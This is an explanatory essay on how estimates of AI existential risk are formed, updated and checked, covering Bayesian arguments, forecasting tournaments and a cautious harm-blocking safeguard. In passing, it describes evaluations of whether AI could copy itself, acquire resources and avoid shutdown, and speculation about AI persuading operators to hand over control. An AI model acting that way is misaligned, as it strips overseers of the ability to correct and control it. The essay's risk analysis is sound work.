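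The worst error is to leave out the true possibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of a standard result about learning. If observations come independently from one unchanging source, and the true theory is on a list of distinct theories and starts with some weight, its weight almost certainly approaches 100% as observations accumulate. If the true theory isn't on the list, the weight goes to the listed theories that are statistically closest to it.

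Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, but a player considers only 50% and 90% as possible chances of heads. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours 50% over 90% by more than four trillion to one, so the player becomes almost certain of something false. Similarly, suppose the real danger from AI is a gradual loss of human control, but a forecaster considers only "sudden takeover" and "no danger". Every year without a sudden takeover will push the forecaster towards "no danger", however much control people lose.

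### Years without a catastrophe

Sceptics sometimes cite the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet as evidence that the risk is low. If each year is a trial with the same unknown risk, and the prior for that risk is Beta(1, 9), then the mean annual risk after n safe years is 1/(10 + n). It falls from 10% to 5% in a decade. With a Beta(100, 900) prior, which also starts at 10%, it falls only to 9.9%.

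In the two-world example, a decade without catastrophe lowers the estimated risk much less than it does under Beta(1, 9). If the risk is spread evenly between now and 2100, the 30% risk in the high-risk world is about 0.48% a year, and the 2% risk in the low-risk world is about 0.03% a year. Ten safe years are then nearly certain in both worlds, so they lower the weight on the high-risk world only from 30% to 29%. Even that drop is too large if the danger begins only when someone builds superintelligence. Safety until then is equally likely in both worlds, so the years before it have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Those years may be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but not about how dangerous it will be.

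Another objection to treating our survival as evidence is that nobody could ever observe the opposite. Every species that asks whether asteroids are a severe threat will find that none wiped out its ancestors, however unlikely their survival was. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* nevertheless treats the fact that humans had time to evolve as conclusive proof that asteroids aren't a severe threat.

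Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a certain catastrophe had a probability P of happening at some point in the past, and that if it did happen, humans still had a probability Q of coming to exist. The probability that people who exist today find the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 9.1%. People who took the 9.1% at face value would underestimate the original risk by a factor of 5.5. The more deadly the catastrophe, the less often survivors will find traces of it. (Asteroids are a fairly easy case, because astronomers can count the ones still in orbit.)

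In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall started from the fact that our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be 10%. At one in 14,000 a year, it would be less than one in a million. They judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect these limits much, but they did not extend that judgment to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as advanced AI.

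Later critics of the anthropic shadow argue that survivors can learn from having survived. Suppose someone jumps with a parachute that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a faulty one opens only one time in six. On average, six of every seven safe landings are with a sound parachute, so after landing, the jumper should be 86% confident that theirs was sound. It would be odd to stay at 50% because they could never have lived to observe a failure. A jumper deciding in advance how to bet after a safe landing would also choose odds of six to one.

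The critics seem right about AI, because today's forecasters were alive before the danger began, just as the jumper was alive before the jump. Ancient catastrophes are a harder case, because they determined whether anyone would exist to ask the question. The dispute has little practical effect on p(doom) until superintelligence exists, because the years before it are weak evidence either way.

### What 22 forecasters expected to change their minds

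One way to avoid choosing likelihoods in hindsight is to write them down years ahead. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked 22 people to do this in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists worried about AI. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on moderated video calls, and looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical member of the concerned group spent 31.

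The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take the risk after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

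The researchers and participants came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For each question, they asked participants how probable the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. They then used conservation of expected evidence to calculate what each participant's p(doom) would be if the event didn't happen.

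The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair, the sceptic's p(doom) was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% if these abilities were found and fall to 19.4% if they weren't, while the sceptic's would hardly change. The gap would grow to 30.3 points or shrink to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that it would shrink on average to 21.5 points, or by about 5%. (A weighted average of their rounded figures gives 21.7.) Most of the expected narrowing would come from the concerned group lowering its estimates if there were no such finding by the deadline.

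The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR made the finding. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the average. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would push their average future credence above 0.1%. To be consistent, someone with a low p(doom) has to expect most future evidence to be reassuring, or at least not very alarming, but they can still change their estimate a lot if it turns out otherwise.

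On some questions, the forecasters disagreed about whether the evidence would raise or lower p(doom). Ten said a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would raise theirs, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

Warning shots raised a similar problem. Participants estimated how p(doom) would change if AI caused two separate events by 2030, the later one killing more people than the earlier. In a ten-minute version of the question, the concerned group's median was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In a more carefully worded version, which took about an hour, the group's medians were 17% and 23%. The sceptics' median in the longer version was 1.3% if the events happened, up from 0.1%. With so few participants,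 the concerned group's reversal might be chance, but we would expect it if people remembered, on reflection, that governments might respond.

Other questions would push the groups further apart. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, but most sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable if those people are likely to notice important evidence first, but less reassuring if both groups are waiting for their own side to change its mind.

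The two groups were closer over longer periods. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, the concerned group gave 40% over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put almost all of its 40% before 2100, whereas the sceptics put about 8% there. Evidence from before 2030 may come too early to settle whether the danger is decades or centuries away.

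The list of questions may also have missed the main disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first claim on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The dispute over that claim is about model structure, and it can treble the mean risk by itself. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues more generally that people often disagree because they see the world differently, which a shared list of questions can hide. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes the more practical complaint that its author couldn't use the cruxes to update a model of the world.

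The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that it hadn't asked how the cruxes were correlated, so nobody knows what the participants would think in 2030 if several of the events had happened.

### Conditional trees and what a question is worth

To find better questions, another team at the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and then for plausible events that would greatly change that estimate. Later events could depend on earlier ones, which produced a tree of conditional probabilities, a simplified Bayesian network. The interviews yielded 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their own views.

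The researchers scored a question by how far its answer would move someone's belief on average. If p is the present credence in doom and C is the event in question, a formula that reproduces the institute's published example is

V = P(C) × D(P(doom | C), p) + P(not C) × D(P(doom | not C), p),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the move from p to q. They then divide V by the largest value it could have, which is the value of learning for certain whether doom will happen. In the example, someone has a p(doom) of 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. The event would take them to 28%, and its absence to 15.7%. The question scores 2.1% of the maximum.

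A small score on this scale can reflect a large change in the estimate. The warning sign in the two-world example moves the estimate from 10.4% to either 17.8% or 6.9%, but scores only 3.8%. Learning for certain which world is real would score only 25%, because most of the uncertainty about doom would remain in either world. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for a typical participant scored 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, so some of the evidence they expected by 2030 was quite useful by this standard.

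McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. Both averages were small, though, and the eight people who scored the questions were all fairly sceptical about AI risk, so worried experts might rank them differently. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded.

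The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Including the response makes the question much less ambiguous than one about a warning shot alone, because deaths that people fail to act on are bad news on almost any view. But a government that waited for this evidence would get it only after the response had failed. A question that scored 3.6% could give earlier warning. It is about whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stopping 5% of its adult citizens from voting.

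### Using a cautious theory instead of the mean

All these updates end with a mean. Bengio and colleagues consider using the same evidence for a safeguard that blocks an AI's action if it is too likely to cause harm, rather than for an estimate of p(doom). They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one of whom is right. If that member expects harm and the others don't, the committee's average estimate of harm will be too low. Acting on the most worried member's estimate would be safe, but some theories are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which members to listen to.

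In the simpler version, the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. The safeguard multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under it, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm. With enough data, this is at least as high as the true probability. In the two-world example, the initial products are 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 for the high-risk world and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for the other, so the cautious estimate is 30% instead of 10.4%. The warning sign wouldn't change it. The estimate would drop to 2% only once the weight on the high-risk world fell below 6.25%.

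Real observations are rarely independent, and an AI's own actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight. They keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it, and take the highest probability of harm among those they keep. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below 5% of its starting value is at most 5%. So if α is less than 5% of that starting value, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true probability.

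If the high-risk world is real, its starting weight of 30% means that α must be below 1.5%. If α is 1.4% and independent warning signs like the original one repeatedly fail to appear, the mean is down to 2.7% after four absences, but the cautious estimate is still 30%. After the fifth, the high-risk world drops out and the cautious estimate falls to 2%. A government that used this rule would ignore the early good news and then respond to all of it at once. The rule still improves on planning for the worst case in a fixed range, where the highest estimate never drops out.

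The guarantee fails if the true theory had a prior of zero, and it leads to too much caution if that prior was tiny. Protecting against a theory with a prior of one in a million would require an α below one in 20 million, and the set would then include many far-fetched theories in which harmless actions are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the posterior for realistic theories.

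They tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The player doesn't know how well each lever pays, and the machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. With a very small α, the safeguard prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every lever, and the player won little. With middling values of α, it did about as well as a safeguard based on the posterior mean, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes fewer. The posterior-mean safeguard prevented every explosion when they set a strict enough limit on acceptable risk. In this test the true theory was always among those considered, the assumption that seems hardest to justify for superintelligence.

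## Can any such estimate be checked?

Bengio and colleagues could check their safeguard by running the simulated machine many times and counting the explosions, but nobody can check an estimate of p(doom) this way. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

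Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to justify the restriction to everyone who would have benefited from those releases. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them to anyone, but a forecaster whose number shapes policy must be able to persuade a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to try.

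### Frequencies, theory and judgment

The usual way to check an estimate is to count similar cases. A car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so a forecaster asked about a Greek exit could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no event has one correct comparison group, but they think human extinction from AI is much less similar to any available group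 than a Greek exit was.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, based on the assumption that it would need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimates can't be used to predict whether people would lose control of such an AI.

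The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament. Forecasters suggested, for example, that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor found no special knowledge behind these ideas. Training has improved forecasts of geopolitical events, but they argue that it can't help much when there is little evidence to work with.

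Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) is a sign of commitment. Scoring rules might also push estimates up. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so anyone who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But the forecaster should report the mean of their distribution, as the paper's own footnote says, and doing so doesn't exaggerate the risk.

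They don't examine why forecasters' estimates might be too low. They say whoever proposes restrictions has the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make up for a forecaster's inability to explain a number. Someone who has called many elections correctly, they say, doesn't become believable when announcing that aliens will land within a year. Doom is also unlikely on most estimates, and when an unlikely event doesn't happen, that provides very little information about how accurate the forecast was.

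Suppose one forecaster puts doom by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without doom, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast is

0.999 / 0.99 = 1.009,

so the observer's confidence in it rises from 50% to 50.2%. If doom does happen, the ratio is ten to one in favour of the higher forecast, but nobody is left to calculate it. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the observer would need to see humanity survive the same danger n times in a row, where

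n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 331.

At 74 years each, that would take more than 24,000 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasts of other rare events can show which forecaster uses small probabilities more sensibly. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other never goes below 1%. They calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect systematic overestimation of tail risks (risks from rare events).

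Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% affect the comparison. A tester who asked only about such rare events could detect the bias with roughly a thousand questions, but the events would have to be independent, and that is still far more questions than any existing tournament has asked.

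A cruder test needs fewer events. A forecaster is well calibrated at 1% if about one in a hundred of the events they give 1% to actually happen. If someone gives 1% to each of 331 unrelated events and none occurs, they probably overestimate small risks, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have only a 3.6% chance of seeing none. We can run this test on forecasts of coups, epidemics and bank failures. But we would still have to judge whether the same habit affects a forecaster's estimate of doom, for which there are no base rates. The comparison with elections and aliens is valid on that point.

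### What a distribution can add

Putting a distribution over p(doom) doesn't make the outcome any more informative. Only the mean affects the expected score, so splitting 10.4% between the low-risk and high-risk worlds doesn't change that score. The split also replaces one uncheckable number with three. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that the size of any allowance for a model being wrong is itself a guess. A hierarchical model is also sensitive to its priors.

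Intervals are less precise than point estimates, but no single outcome could contradict "between 4.8% and 16%" either. A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility is compatible with almost anything.

A distribution can be tested as a forecast of its holder's later estimates. If someone expects research to move their estimate to 2% or 30% within five years, but it is still 10.4% at the end of that time, they were wrong about how much the research would reveal. An estimate of 10.4% alone can't be tested this way. The distribution also shows whether the headline figure is a mean or a median, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is often unclear. But if its holder can't name anything that would shift the weights on the two worlds, the charge of false precision seems right.

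### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

The best track record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the project.

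The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This method had worked well for forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because it depends on extra effort making forecasts more accurate. They also expect participants in any later tournament to start from the published medians, which would bring the forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

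The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did little to change either side's views. The later adversarial collaboration had a similar result.

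By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

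| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results by itself favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they probably favour them by not much more, because all four largely reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1. The specialists had no such advantage elsewhere. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

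Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores therefore give an official almost no help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. More results might still reveal a connection, since only a minority of the 38 questions were about AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists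 gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates without a scenario.

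| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not strictly estimates of p(doom), because they include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out a permanent takeover that kills few people. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so even people who expect rapid progress see considerable risk from other causes.

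The panel may also underestimate the chance of rapid progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Together with the tournament results, the score is still fairly good evidence that forecasters have underestimated what AI can do. If they are also underestimating progress by 2030, the rapid row of the table deserves more weight than they gave it. This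 doesn't show whether the 10% in that row is right, because a forecaster can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its dangers.

Language models now make forecasts of the same kind. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. The median probability of an AI catastrophe of this size was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the experts' 2% and 5%. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the institute, reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ordinary questions. Models can also answer huge numbers of questions, which would make a test with a thousand rare events much more practical. But people would still have to write the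 questions and find out what happened.

### Intermediate steps and conditional forecasts

Forecasts of much of what would lead up to doom can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how the length of task that AI can complete will grow. The panel has also forecast smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, and a yearly record of such events would soon show whether the forecasters were too worried or too relaxed.

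Writers disagree about how much we could learn about extinction from such a record. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe today's technology instead of the systems people fear. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both follow the same physics, but an accident in which an AI misreads a sensor may have little in common with a takeover by a superintelligence. Smaller harms seem more useful for testing particular steps in an argument, such as whether companies fix a dangerous fault once it has killed someone.

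Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. In a study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models achieved certain test results. People can check whether the models achieve those results, and experts who agreed to the 1.5% in advance can't easily go back to 0.3% when they do. But one year without an epidemic would do little to show which figure was more accurate. AI progress up to 2030 will also follow only one path, whether slow, rapid or somewhere in between, so nobody will be able to observe directly whether rapid progress multiplied the risk by five.

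*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them, about a year before the essay appeared. The models have improved since then, but nobody yet knows by how much on conditional questions.

Questions that are easy to check can also leave out what matters. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a measure they thought was of little use to a government. The 2026 panel had a similar problem when it gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government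 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models were already public.

### The replies, and what the critics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, a judgment that compares the risk with and without restrictions. One of their readers asked whether uncertainty weakens the case for inaction as well as the case for restriction. A government that doesn't restrict AI is also acting on some view of the danger, whether or not it states a probability.

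Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that this makes the number useful. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That test is demanding. Even a precaution cheap enough to be worth paying for whether the risk is low or high fails it unless the precaution has other benefits. A government could wait for proof of the danger before paying for a more expensive precaution, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence may come too late.

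Defenders of forecasting also say that refusing to state a probability only hides it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, argues that stated probabilities make people accountable because others can track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for progress, and Narayanan advises the 2026 panel. They reject it for extinction, where there is no track record to check. They also doubt that numbers make meaning clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, counted herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They would prefer plain warnings without numbers. But one official could take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 30% without either noticing that they disagree.

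They accept more of the reply that a stated model can be corrected. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they allow that the evidence could improve, though they don't expect it to. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so and dismiss surveys that only collect and combine researchers' numbers.

Such explanations can be useful even without new evidence about AI. Bates published his data and method, so readers could trace his 1.6% to his choice of average and his assumption that the steps were independent. But correcting those choices couldn't show whether the survey answers he started from were accurate.
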